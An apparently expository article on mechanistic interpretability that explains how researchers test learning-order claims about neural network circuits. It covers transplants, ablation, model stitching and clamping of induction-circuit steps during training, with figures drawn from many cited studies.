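# Transplanting trained circuits to test how neural networks learn behaviours

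## Circuits, learning order and what a transplant tests

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of values that are adjusted during training on examples. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of trained networks, have traced some abilities to circuits, which are small sets of network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers often explain how a network acquired such an ability by making a learning-order claim, meaning a claim that the network learned behaviour B when it did because part A had, or had not yet, formed.

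Transplant experiments test these claims. A researcher copies a trained part from one network (the donor) into another (the recipient), or into a different checkpoint (a copy of a network's weights saved at one point in training). If a claim is right, the recipient should show the behaviour, or learn it sooner than it would without the part.

A network's weights are the values adjusted during training, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes from a particular input, so they vary with the input. Copying weights gives the recipient network machinery that works on any input, whereas overwriting an activation fixes a single intermediate result, and only for as long as the experimenter keeps overwriting it.

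A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at every position, a probability for each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that followed, so a lower loss means better prediction. Training starts from random weights. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this many thousands of times. The procedure does not specify which circuits form or in what order.

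### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out a way of describing them that much circuit research has since adopted. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream: the running vector at each token position that every transformer layer reads from and adds to. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result, so the state after layer L is a plain sum. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as

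h_L = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L)

where h_0 is the embedding and the other terms are the contributions of each layer's attention heads and of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The MLP works on each position separately, multiplying its vector by one weight matrix, applying a nonlinear function to every entry and multiplying by a second matrix. Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. At every position, a head computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at each position up to and including that one, then converts these scores into weights that sum to one. These weights, called the attention pattern, are how much each position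 reads from itself and each earlier position. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, while the values and output matrix determine what information it moves. The model used for the transplants in *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) has 127 million weights, 12 layers of 12 heads each, a residual stream 768 numbers wide and heads that work with vectors of 64 numbers.

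This additive design makes it feasible to move a single part, since a head interacts with the rest of the network only by reading from the residual stream and adding to it. The design also creates the main obstacle. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads or writes it, would not change the network's behaviour. There is therefore no reason to expect two networks that started from different random weights to store the same information in the same directions. A transplanted head may read from directions in which the recipient stores something else, or nothing.

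### The induction circuit

The induction circuit, which recurs throughout this literature, continues repeated sequences. It consists of a previous-token head in an early layer and an induction head in a later one. Fittschen and colleagues trace it on the sequence "a b c a b", where the right continuation is "c".

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c | a | b |
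| Added by the previous-token head | – | "preceded by a" | "preceded by b" | "preceded by c" | "preceded by a" |
| Matches the query "b" from position 4 | no | no | yes | no | no |

The previous-token head puts nearly all its attention on the position just before the current one, whatever the tokens are, and copies the identity of the token there to the current position. The vector at position 2, which began as the embedding of "c", now also carries the information "preceded by b". In the later layer, the induction head builds its query at the final position from the current token, "b", and its keys from what the previous-token head added. The best match is at position 2, so the induction head attends there. The value at position 2 comes from the token there, "c". The head adds this value to the vector at the final position, which raises the score of "c" as the next token.

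One-layer transformers never form induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains that a lone head scores a pair of positions using only the two tokens at those positions, so it has no access to the token before the one it might attend to. A head in an earlier layer has to supply that information.

This mechanism fixes only the order of computation within one pass through the network, so the previous-token head need not form first during training. The two heads could both start weak and develop together, each making the other slightly more useful.

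The circuit matches tokens by identity and ignores their meaning, so researchers can detect it using random tokens. Fittschen and colleagues feed a model 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once, and measure how much of a head's attention goes from a token in the repeat to the token that followed its first occurrence. The score expected by chance is about 0.008, and they count a head as an induction head if it scores above 0.3. The test also works on a network with new embeddings, which makes it convenient after a transplant.

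### What watching a training run can establish

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers throughout training and found that induction heads form abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. During the same period, the models become much better at in-context learning, using earlier text to predict later text. The study measures this by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th.

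The same curves would appear if the heads caused the improvement, which is the natural reading, or if both depended on some third development. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the network may learn at this point how to combine layers through the residual stream, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms. The two changes may also coincide by chance, since a great deal happens early in training. Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, still described the match between the heads and the change in loss as an "interesting coincidence".

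A larger observational study has the same difficulty. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 published checkpoints per model, spread over 300 billion tokens of training. It tested models of 70 million to 12 billion weights on four simple tasks. In one, the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In another, it must give a later end year for a war that began in 1732. The other two test pronoun gender and subject-verb agreement.

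For the models with up to 2.8 billion weights, Tigges and colleagues then searched each checkpoint for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance on a task. To check a circuit, they replaced all activations outside it with activations from a misleading input, such as the same sentence with the names swapped. They also scored the heads in these circuits for roles that earlier research had described. For instance, name-mover heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and successor heads favour the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday".

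In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and the models began to succeed at the year task immediately afterwards. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models' first success at the name task. Tigges and colleagues conclude from this timing, and from the importance of these heads in the circuits, that one can be "reasonably sure that they are responsible for the emergence of performance".

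They may well be right, but the timing does not show it. All the Pythia models learn from the same text, and Tigges and colleagues suggest that models may pick up tasks in order of how often the data require them. In that case, the make-up of the text could determine when both the head and the behaviour appear, which would also explain why small and large models agree. The checkpoints are also too sparse to time events precisely. From step 1,000 onwards they lie 1,000 training steps apart, at 2.1 million tokens a step, so only three fall between 2 and 8 billion tokens, and "just before" can mean a difference of one checkpoint. Denser checkpoints would give a more precise order of events, as would progress measures, which track a circuit's growth before the behaviour changes, but even a precise order would not show that one event caused another.

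### What removing a part can establish

Researchers usually go further and ablate the part. They delete it from the finished network, or replace its activations with zeros or an average, and measure what the network can no longer do. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads and found that, in small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

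Barez and colleagues note that ablating an induction head in the final model gives causal evidence that the head is necessary at that checkpoint, but does not support the stronger claim that the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. For evidence on formation, they point to the "smeared key" experiment by Olsson and colleagues, which changes the architecture so that the circuit forms more easily.

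A part's role in a trained network can differ from its role in learning. An ability may arise without a part and later come to depend on it, or a part may support the ability at first and later go unused. The 160-million-weight Pythia model has what looks much like an example of the second case. One head in layer 4 began name-moving after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model went on solving the task. Tigges and colleagues found that the steps of the computation stayed the same through such handovers, while the heads that performed them changed. Ablating the layer-4 head at the end of training would probably have little effect on name-moving, and would reveal nothing about what the head contributed when the skill first appeared.

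Ablation can be misleading even about what a component does in the trained network. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reviews evidence that later components can compensate for an ablated one, so the measured damage reflects the network's capacity for self-repair as well as the ablated component's own contribution.

An experiment in *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) shows how large the gap can be. The paper studies models that learn to produce a behaviour from texts warning against it. It identifies four features (recurring patterns in the activations) that were unusually strong in the relevant contexts. Setting them to zero in the finished model had no effect, and the unwanted behaviour still appeared in 88 per cent of cases. Holding them at zero during fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrow set of examples, reduced the rate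 to 0 per cent, with a modest loss of general coding ability. An ablation of the finished model alone would have suggested that the features were irrelevant. Only a comparison with other features, zeroed in the same way, can show whether these features mattered in particular.

### Four claims and the operations that test them

The statement that a network does B "because of" part A can thus mean any of four things:

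- A is sufficient for B now: put A into a network that lacks B, and B appears without more training.
- A is necessary for B now: take A away, and B fails.
- Having A early speeds the later learning of B.
- Lacking A prevents the later learning of B.

Only the statements about later learning are claims about learning order, and no amount of evidence about the finished network can establish them. Each claim requires its own operation and its own comparison.

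| Claim | Operation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient now | Transplant, with no further training | The recipient before the transplant |
| Necessary now | Re-draw or ablation, with no further training | The intact donor |
| Early presence speeds learning | Graft, or clamp to the finished part's activations, during training | The same recipient, trained without the part |
| Absence prevents learning | Clamp to zero, or freeze in the untrained state, during training | The same network, trained freely |

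A transplant copies a trained part into another network or another checkpoint. The part is sufficient in that recipient if B appears at once. If B doesn't appear, the part may still be the right one, because the recipient may store the part's inputs in other directions. Tests that overwrite activations can also overstate sufficiency. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* notes in its review that such an intervention can flip a model's behaviour through a direction that the undisturbed model never uses. Sufficiency is also usually incomplete. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of behavioural variance.

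Re-drawing a part means replacing its weights in the donor with fresh random ones and keeping everything else. Without further training, this amounts to an ablation. If the network is then trained, the experiment tests whether the rest of the donor still has a head start without the part. It cannot show that the part's absence prevents learning, because the part can form again during training.

A graft is a transplant of weights into a recipient network that then trains further. It is the most direct test of whether having a part early speeds up learning. But training keeps changing the grafted weights, so faster learning shows that the part was a good starting point but not how it changed afterwards. Freezing the part, which means excluding its weights from updates while the rest of the network trains, ensures that anything the recipient learns is built around an unchanged part. Freezing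 an untrained part prevents it from ever forming.

Clamping holds an activation, rather than a weight, at a chosen value throughout training. An experimenter can supply one finished part of an induction circuit by forcing a head to attend to the previous token from the first step, or withhold that part by holding the head's output at zero. Withholding a part is the closest thing to a test of prevention. But a network that has not learned B after 100,000 steps may learn it after 200,000, perhaps in a different way, so "prevents" in a published result generally means "prevents within the training time allowed".

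A successful graft shows that A can speed the learning of B, but ordinary networks might still learn B in some other way, before A exists. To explain an ordinary run, the experimenter also needs to observe that A comes first when nobody intervenes. Checkpoint studies such as that of Tigges and colleagues are therefore still useful, because they can provide this observation.

### Measuring how much a transplant recovers

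The outcome of a graft is seldom all or nothing. A common way to express it is the recovery share, the part of the donor's advantage over the baseline that a transplant reproduces:

recovery share = (baseline loss − transplant loss) / (baseline loss − donor loss) × 100%

The baseline is a network that starts from random weights, and the donor figure comes from a network that starts with the donor's full set of transferred weights. All the networks train on the same text for the same time before their loss is measured. Suppose the baseline reaches a loss of 4.0, the full donor 3.0, and a random network with the grafted circuit 3.2. The full donor improves on the baseline by 1.0 and the graft improves on it by 0.8, so the recovery share is 80 per cent.

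The figure can exceed 100 per cent if the graft does better than the full donor, or fall below zero if the graft harms performance. It becomes unreliable when the donor's advantage is small. With an advantage of 0.05, a chance difference of 0.02 between two training runs moves the figure by 40 percentage points. It also applies only to the point in training at which it is measured, because the denominator shrinks as the baseline catches up.

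The share also depends on the scale. Fittschen and colleagues compute their shares on perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. In the invented example, the three perplexities would be about 54.6, 20.1 and 24.5, and the same graft would score 87 per cent instead of 80. Shares from different studies are comparable only if they use the same scale.

A recovery share alone is weak evidence about the circuit. Trained weights differ from random ones in many general ways, such as their overall size, and some of these may make a network easier to train whatever the weights compute. An experimenter should therefore at least graft a second part of equal size, chosen at random from the same layers of the same donor. This part must also be trained, because fresh random weights would only reproduce the baseline. If the random part in the example brought the loss to 3.7, it would recover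 30 per cent, and only the remaining 50 percentage points would count in favour of the circuit. The correction can be large. Fittschen and colleagues recovered 79 per cent of the gain by grafting their donor's first layer with six heads of the induction circuit, but the same layer with six randomly chosen heads recovered 37 per cent. Barez and colleagues recommend the equivalent check for ablations, because removing any sizeable part of a network is likely to do some damage.

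A control transplant of randomly chosen heads should at least match the circuit in size, but circuit heads may also differ from random ones in ways other than their function. For example, they may have larger weights or write more strongly to the residual stream. A stricter control would match those properties too, or would use a hand-built circuit to give the recipient the computation without any of the donor's weights.

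## Joining parts of different networks: freezing and stitching

A transplanted part can compute the right function and still fail in the recipient network, because the two networks may represent the same information in different coordinates. Researchers ran into this problem years before anyone transplanted a circuit, when they began copying, freezing and joining whole layers of image classifiers.

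### The same information in different coordinates

Suppose two small image networks, A and B, both measure how round and how red an object is, and both store the result as a vector of two numbers. Network A gives each property its own number, so an object with roundness 5 and redness 10 becomes (5, 10). Network B rotates the two measurements by about 53 degrees:

B's vector = (0.6 × roundness − 0.8 × redness, 0.8 × roundness + 0.6 × redness)

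In B, the same object becomes (−5, 10). To get the roundness, B's next layer multiplies the first number by 0.6 and the second by 0.8 and adds the results, which gives −3 + 8 = 5, the right answer. If an experimenter replaces B's first layer with A's, the next layer does the same calculation on (5, 10) and gets 3 + 8 = 11.

| Object | A's vector | B's vector | Roundness B computes from its own vector | Roundness B computes from A's vector |
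|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundness 5, redness 0 | (5, 0) | (3, 4) | 5 | 3 |
| Roundness 0, redness 5 | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) | 0 | 4 |
| Roundness 5, redness 10 | (5, 10) | (−5, 10) | 5 | 11 |

A's vector contains all the information in B's, because applying B's rotation to it produces B's vector exactly. B then works as before. The correction is a matrix of four numbers here, and of about 590,000 (768 × 768) for vectors of 768 numbers.

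Networks can also differ by a permutation, which reorders the same numbers, such as (10, 5) instead of (5, 10). A transformer's residual stream allows any rotation, but inside an MLP a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so a rotation would usually change the result. Reordering the numbers doesn't change the result, provided the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Real networks rarely match exactly under either operation, because training also produces differences in what they store.

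### Freezing copied layers and training the rest

One way around the mismatch is to give the recipient's upper layers (those nearer the output) new random weights and train them on top of the copied layers, so that they can learn to use whatever coordinates they receive. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, did this with an eight-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. They randomly split the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into halves A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained one network on each half. They then copied the first n layers of a trained network, for every n from 1 to 7, froze them and trained new upper layers on B.

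As a control, they took the copied layers from the network that had already learned B. This should not have lowered accuracy, since the original network's upper layers had worked well with those same lower layers. With one or two copied layers, the new network matched the original's accuracy of 62.5 per cent. With three it did worse, with four or five worse still, and with six or seven it came close to the original again, when little remained to relearn. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the loss to fragile co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other while they trained together, and the upper layers could not relearn their part alone. The loss disappeared when the copied layers trained along with the rest.

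In the transplants from A to B, layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly, and accuracy fell clearly once the copy included layer 4 or more. The control shows that lost co-adaptation accounted for most of the fall at layers 3 to 5, and that the layers' specialisation in the classes they were trained on dominated only at layers 6 and 7. Without the control, the whole fall would look like specialisation. Specialisation mattered more when the tasks had less in common. By the last copied layer, the loss was 8 percentage points for random halves of ImageNet, but 25 points when one half held man-made objects and the other natural ones.

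Yosinski and colleagues also let the layers from A continue training on B, which makes them grafts. These networks ended up 1.6 percentage points more accurate on average than the network trained only on B. Longer training does not explain the gain, because copies from B that trained for equally long did not improve in this way. But the donor had trained on 500 other classes of object, which may be enough to explain it. The comparison measures accuracy after 450,000 training steps, so it does not show whether the upper layers learned sooner because the lower ones were already trained.

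The control matters more for transplant experiments in general, because it shows that frozen layers can make learning harder even when they are known to work and the task is the one they were trained for. If an experimenter freezes a trained part and the rest of the network learns poorly, that does not show that the part was the wrong one.

An experiment on induction circuits suggests that the outcome also depends on the recipient's starting weights. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues describe training small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each input shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the characters. The network must give that character's label. The labels change at random between inputs, so the network has to look them up in the input, which an induction circuit can do. The researchers trained networks from three random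 seeds (5, 6 and 7), which set the starting weights. All three formed induction circuits, with several previous-token heads in the first layer.

They then gave a second layer the starting weights of seed 5 and trained it on top of a frozen, trained first layer from each network in turn. It learned much faster on the first layer that had also started from seed 5. Singh and colleagues conclude that the directions in which a first layer writes its output depend on the initial weights. The seed-5 first layer had trained alongside a second layer with the same starting weights, so it had probably come to write in directions to which those weights already responded slightly.

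The evidence is thin, since every run used the same starting weights for the second layer. The first layer from seed 5 might be a better one for any second layer to learn from. Pairing second layers from seeds 6 and 7 with all three first layers would settle this. Still, the result fits the one from 2014, when Yosinski and colleagues gave the upper layers new random weights even when they copied from the same network, so the upper layers never started from the weights that the copied layers had originally trained with. If the effect is general, a donor that shares the recipient's seed gives a graft a head start unrelated to what the part computes, while a donor from another seed can make a useful part look useless. Singh and colleagues cite this problem as their reason for clamping activations instead of weights in their main experiments.

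### Training only a translator

Model stitching leaves both networks unchanged and trains only a small map between them. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method to find out whether different image networks capture the same visual information. They kept the upper layers of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, and replaced its lower layers with those of another network. They joined the two parts with a stitching layer, a bank of linear filters, which they trained on the ImageNet labels. The replacement layers came from networks trained on ImageNet, Places (a collection of scene photographs) or a mixture of the two.

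| Joined after convolutional layer | Error with ImageNet donor | Error with Places donor | Error with mixed donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

The intact AlexNet had an error of 43 per cent. Without a stitching layer, the joined networks had an error above 99 per cent, about as bad as guessing among 1,000 classes. Nearly all of that failure came from mismatched coordinates, since a linear stitching layer repaired it. The exception was the Places donor's fifth layer, which left a gap of 22 percentage points even after stitching, as one would expect if higher layers keep mainly what their own task requires.

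Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned the method into a general measurement. With A as the donor of the lower layers and B as the recipient, the stitching penalty at layer ℓ is

penalty = min over s of Loss(B_>ℓ ∘ s ∘ A_≤ℓ) − Loss(B)

Here A_≤ℓ is the first ℓ layers of A, B_>ℓ is everything above layer ℓ in B, and s is the stitching layer. The symbol ∘ means that the function on its left takes the output of the one on its right as input. The minimum is over all maps of a permitted simple kind, and in practice training finds an approximate minimum. If B misclassifies 5 per cent of test images and the stitched network 7 per cent, the penalty is 2 percentage points. A negative penalty means the stitched network outperforms B.

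Bansal and colleagues used maps that treat every image position alike in convolutional networks and every token alike in transformers. They worked mainly with ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Joining two networks that differed only in their random seed lowered accuracy by at most about 3 points, whichever layer they were joined at. On ImageNet, joining lower layers trained without labels to the upper layers of a network trained with labels lowered accuracy by up to 5 points.

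Some penalties were negative, meaning that stitching improved the network. A network trained on 10,000 images improved when its lower layers were replaced with those of a network trained on 25,000, and a narrower network improved when given the lower layers of a wider one. Bansal and colleagues infer that successful networks converge on similar internal representations, and that more data, width or training time yields better versions of the same representations.

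### Whether the stitching layer does the work itself

A sufficiently flexible map could learn the task itself, and the penalty would then not be evidence about the donor. Bansal and colleagues used only linear maps for this reason, and checked the restriction by stitching the lower layers of an untrained network to trained upper layers. The penalty was high when they stitched at the upper layers, so the map could not make up for missing features there. It was low at the first few layers, so a good result there is weak evidence that the donor has learned anything. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also proposes stitching from a randomly initialised network to quantify unwanted learning.

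Stitching came into doubt because some joins worked when they should have failed. Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Model Stitching*, found that stitches between very different depths of small image networks can reach high accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, joined layers within a single network, where each layer should match itself best. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. When they trained the stitching layer on the classification task, as Bansal and colleagues had, layers matched themselves best in only 64 per cent of cases for the ResNets and 24 per cent for the transformers.

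Balogh and Jelasity propose that the map learns to produce activations unlike any that occur in the recipient in normal use, which happen to push its upper layers towards the right answer. They trained detectors for unusual activations to test this. Their remedy is direct matching, which fits the map without using the task, so that A's translated activations are as close as possible to B's own activations for the same image. With direct matching, every layer matched itself best. Between ResNets trained from different seeds, direct matching picked out the corresponding layer in 66 per cent of cases, against 35 per cent for task training. Between transformers, direct matching did so in only 12 per cent of cases.

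A more fundamental criticism is that networks holding very different information can be stitched successfully, as Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. In one experiment, they trained a donor on plain patches of colour and a recipient on grey handwritten digits, then trained the map to send each colour to a digit class. The recipient classified digits with 99 per cent accuracy, and the stitched network reached 100 per cent on the colours, even though its input images contained no digits.

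Smith and colleagues also tested stitching without a donor network. They drew a random vector for each class, scattered artificial activations around it and stitched these to an ImageNet network. Accuracy at the later layers was 100 per cent, well above the 76 per cent that the ImageNet network achieves on photographs. They attribute such results to clustering, and accuracy dropped when they made the groups more diffuse. If a donor's activations already form a tight group for each class, the map only has to move each group to a place that the recipient assigns to the desired class. If there are ten groups and their centres are linearly independent, some linear map can send the centres to any ten places. The random-network control does not detect this effect, because an untrained network does not group its activations by class.

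Smith and colleagues also dispute that a negative penalty identifies the better representation. Colour-based lower layers improved a shape-based recipient, but at some layers the reverse was also true, and two representations cannot each be better than the other. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a good map may exist that training did not find. The artificial clusters scored below 5 per cent at the first two places where Smith and colleagues joined them to the ImageNet network, but the researchers suggest that longer training might have raised these scores.

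Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, accept the criticism and change the training images. For each photograph, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until A's lower layers respond almost exactly as they do to the photograph. They train the map to reproduce B's own responses to these images, then test the stitched network on ordinary photographs. If B relies on the same cues as A, it also responds to the noise much as it does to the photograph, so the map also works on photographs. Otherwise, B's responses to the noise have little to do with the photograph, and the map fails.

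They tried this with a donor that had learned to classify images by a coloured pixel added to each one, and a recipient that had never seen such pixels. The two scored as highly similar at the deeper layers under ordinary stitching, even with direct matching, so Balogh and Jelasity's remedy does not resolve the objection raised by Smith and colleagues. With the noise images, agreement between the stitched network and the recipient quickly fell to chance as the join moved deeper. It fell far less for two networks that differed only in their random seed.

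This is the best available reply, although Athanasiadis and colleagues point out that nobody has an independent measure of true similarity to check it against. They also tested only image classifiers.

### Stitching language models

Language models offer a harder test in one respect, because they choose among tens of thousands of possible next tokens and cannot sort their inputs into ten groups. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined smaller and larger models from the same family. Their stitching layer multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. They trained one layer in each direction by direct matching, with an added penalty if mapping a vector to the other model and back did not return the original. The resulting losses on a collection of web text were as follows.

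| Smaller and larger model | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Lower layers of smaller, upper layers of larger | Lower layers of larger, upper layers of smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million and 160 million weights | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion and 9 billion weights | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Relative to the model that supplies the upper layers, the penalties range from 0.21 (the large Gemma model feeding the small one) to 0.92 (the reverse). The stitched models still predict text, so much of the information survives a linear translation, but none of them beats even the smaller model alone. This seems to conflict with Bansal and colleagues' finding that better lower layers improve a weaker network. The training target probably explains part of the difference, because a map trained to imitate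 the recipient's own activations can at best match the recipient's performance, while a map trained on the task can exceed it.

Chen and colleagues also used the maps to move steering vectors between models. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, in this case the language of its responses. Vectors moved between the Gemma models worked about as well as the receiving model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others. An average penalty can therefore hide large differences between features, and a map that preserves most of a model's predictions may still lose the feature that a transplanted circuit depends on.

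They also moved sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained tools that break activations down into interpretable features. Starting from a translated autoencoder cut the computation needed to train one for the larger Pythia model by 30 to 50 per cent. This gave the new autoencoder a head start in learning, but the language model itself did not change.

When a transplant without a stitching layer fails, the reason can be ambiguous. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small on simple English stories or on various kinds of computer code, and measured how well their activations predict people's brain responses to English sentences. The activations in the tenth of the story model's twelve layers had a correlation of 0.114 with those responses. When Parra put all twelve layers on top of a code model's embeddings, the correlation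 was only about 0.07 for three of the code models and −0.01 for the fourth. When Parra also transplanted the story model's embeddings, the first four layers were enough to reach the story model's own correlation.

The donor's layers depend on the embeddings they were trained with. A code model's embeddings might hold the relevant information about English words in different coordinates, or they might lack it. As Parra notes, a failed transplant cannot show which is true without a learned stitch. Training only the embeddings on the English stories helped every code model, which is consistent with both possibilities. The transplants used a single donor and one recipient for each kind of code, so they cannot show how much the result varies with the seed.

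### Why compatibility says little about learning order

A low stitching penalty that survives these checks shows that B's upper layers can use what A's lower layers compute after only a linear translation. This is evidence that A's lower layers, as trained, are sufficient for the behaviour in B. It does not show how either network's layers developed, because both networks finish training before they are joined, and only the stitching layer changes afterwards. If A had formed its previous-token head long before its induction head, while B had formed the two together, the finished networks could still be stitched together with no penalty.

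Stitching together different checkpoints of one training run comes closer to testing how a network learns. Bansal and colleagues took lower layers after 40, 80 and 160 passes through the training data and joined them to the upper layers from after 80 passes. Lower layers from the end of training still worked with the earlier upper layers and improved the network's performance, and the lowest layers reached their final quality first. This shows the order in which layers settle, but the experiment didn't intervene in the training run. The lowest layers may settle first simply because their task is easiest.

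In a further experiment, they identified layers that needed little data, trained them on 5,000 images, froze them and trained the others on the full set of 50,000. With about half its layers frozen, the network came within 2 to 3 percentage points of normal accuracy. The other layers can evidently learn to work with these frozen ones. To show that this is because the frozen layers had already learned enough, one would need to compare the result with that of freezing the same layers before any training.

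A learning-order claim concerns a recipient that does not have the behaviour yet, and stitching does not work on such a recipient. The stitching map is trained to fit the donor's activations to upper layers that can already use them, and an untrained recipient has no such layers. The experimenter has to let the recipient learn, and mismatched coordinates can slow that learning just as a missing part would. Using several donor seeds for each recipient would show how large this effect is. Clamping avoids much of it where the clamped quantity means the same thing in every network. For example, an attention pattern refers only to positions in the text, regardless of how the network's residual stream is arranged.

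## Supplying a finished computation during training

If a network is slow to learn an ability because it lacks one step of the computation, supplying that step from the start should help it learn faster. Experimenters can do this without transplanting weights, either by building the step into the architecture or by clamping activations to the values that a trained circuit would produce. The rest of the network then trains as usual.

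### Building the previous token into the keys

Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key also contains information about the previous token, which a one-layer transformer otherwise lacks. In their "smeared key" models, each head has one extra trainable number, α, and the key at position j becomes

new key_j = σ(α) × key_j + (1 − σ(α)) × key_(j−1)

where σ converts α into a number between 0 and 1. Take the sequence "a b c a b" again. If σ(α) is near 0, the position of "c" carries almost exactly the key of "b". The query from the final "b" therefore matches at "c", and the head can copy "c" without help from a previous-token head.

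If induction heads account for most in-context learning, smeared keys should make one-layer models improve abruptly and might make deeper models do so sooner. If the heads are only one of several major causes, some of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning, and models with two or more layers developed it earlier than they did without smeared keys.

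This is stronger evidence than a match between two curves because the researchers intervened and the timing changed. But the network still has to learn a useful α and everything that builds on it, so smeared keys don't supply a finished part. Smeared keys also help with any computation that depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens, whether or not an induction head performs it. Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where other mechanisms may also matter.

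### Clamping an induction circuit step by step

Singh and colleagues controlled the steps of the circuit one by one. They used the task from their seed experiment, in which a two-layer, attention-only transformer must look up a handwritten character's label in the input. The standard set-up has 50 characters from the Omniglot collection, five labels and eight heads in each layer. An input has the form "A 0 B 1 A", where the letters stand for pictures of characters and the right answer is 0.

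In an ordinary run, the loss soon settles at about 0.69, where the network splits its prediction evenly between the two labels in the input and is right half the time. After a plateau, the loss drops suddenly and accuracy reaches 99.99 per cent. The trained network also works on characters and label pairs that were not in the training data, so it has not simply memorised the inputs.

Singh and colleagues divide the induction circuit into five steps:

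1. A head in layer 1 attends to the previous token.
2. The same head copies that token's identity into the vector at the current position.
3. A head in layer 2 reads its query, key and value from the right directions in the residual stream. They call this routing.
4. The layer-2 head matches its query to the same content in a key.
5. It copies the value, which holds the label, to the output.

To supply step 1, they fixed the attention of one layer-1 head at 1 on the previous position and 0 everywhere else, for every input, from the start of training.

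Supplying the whole of layer 1 takes two passes through the network. In the first pass, layer 2 receives the embeddings "A A 0 B A". This is the original input shifted one position to the right, as a perfect previous-token head would deliver it, except that the final "A" stays in place to provide the query. The researchers keep only layer 2's attention patterns from this pass. In the second pass, layer 2 receives the original input, "A 0 B 1 A", and the stored patterns determine which positions it reads from.

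In these experiments, the researchers focus on the circuit through a single layer-2 head, head 3. They supply matching by setting the head's attention on the correct label to 1. They supply copying by turning the head's attention scores for the two labels directly into the network's output scores and ruling out all other labels.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
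| Nothing | All five steps | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Step 1 | Steps 2 to 5 | Plateau and drop of similar shape |
| Steps 1 and 2 (layer 1) | Steps 3 to 5 | Sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Layer 1 and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Layer 1 and copying | Matching in layer 2 | Close to a smooth exponential |
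| Layer 1 and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

Singh and colleagues give these lengths in iterations, but an appendix implies that the numbers count training sequences, and the network trains on 32 of those at a time. The ratios are the same either way.

### Three subcircuits

On a smooth exponential curve, the network improves fastest at the start and never waits. Singh and colleagues take such a curve as a sign that the steps still to be learned do not hold each other up. A plateau and sudden drop suggest that they do. On this reasoning, they group the five steps into three subcircuits:

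- **Layer 1:** steps 1 and 2.
- **Matching:** step 4 and the routing of queries and keys.
- **Copying:** step 5 and the routing of values.

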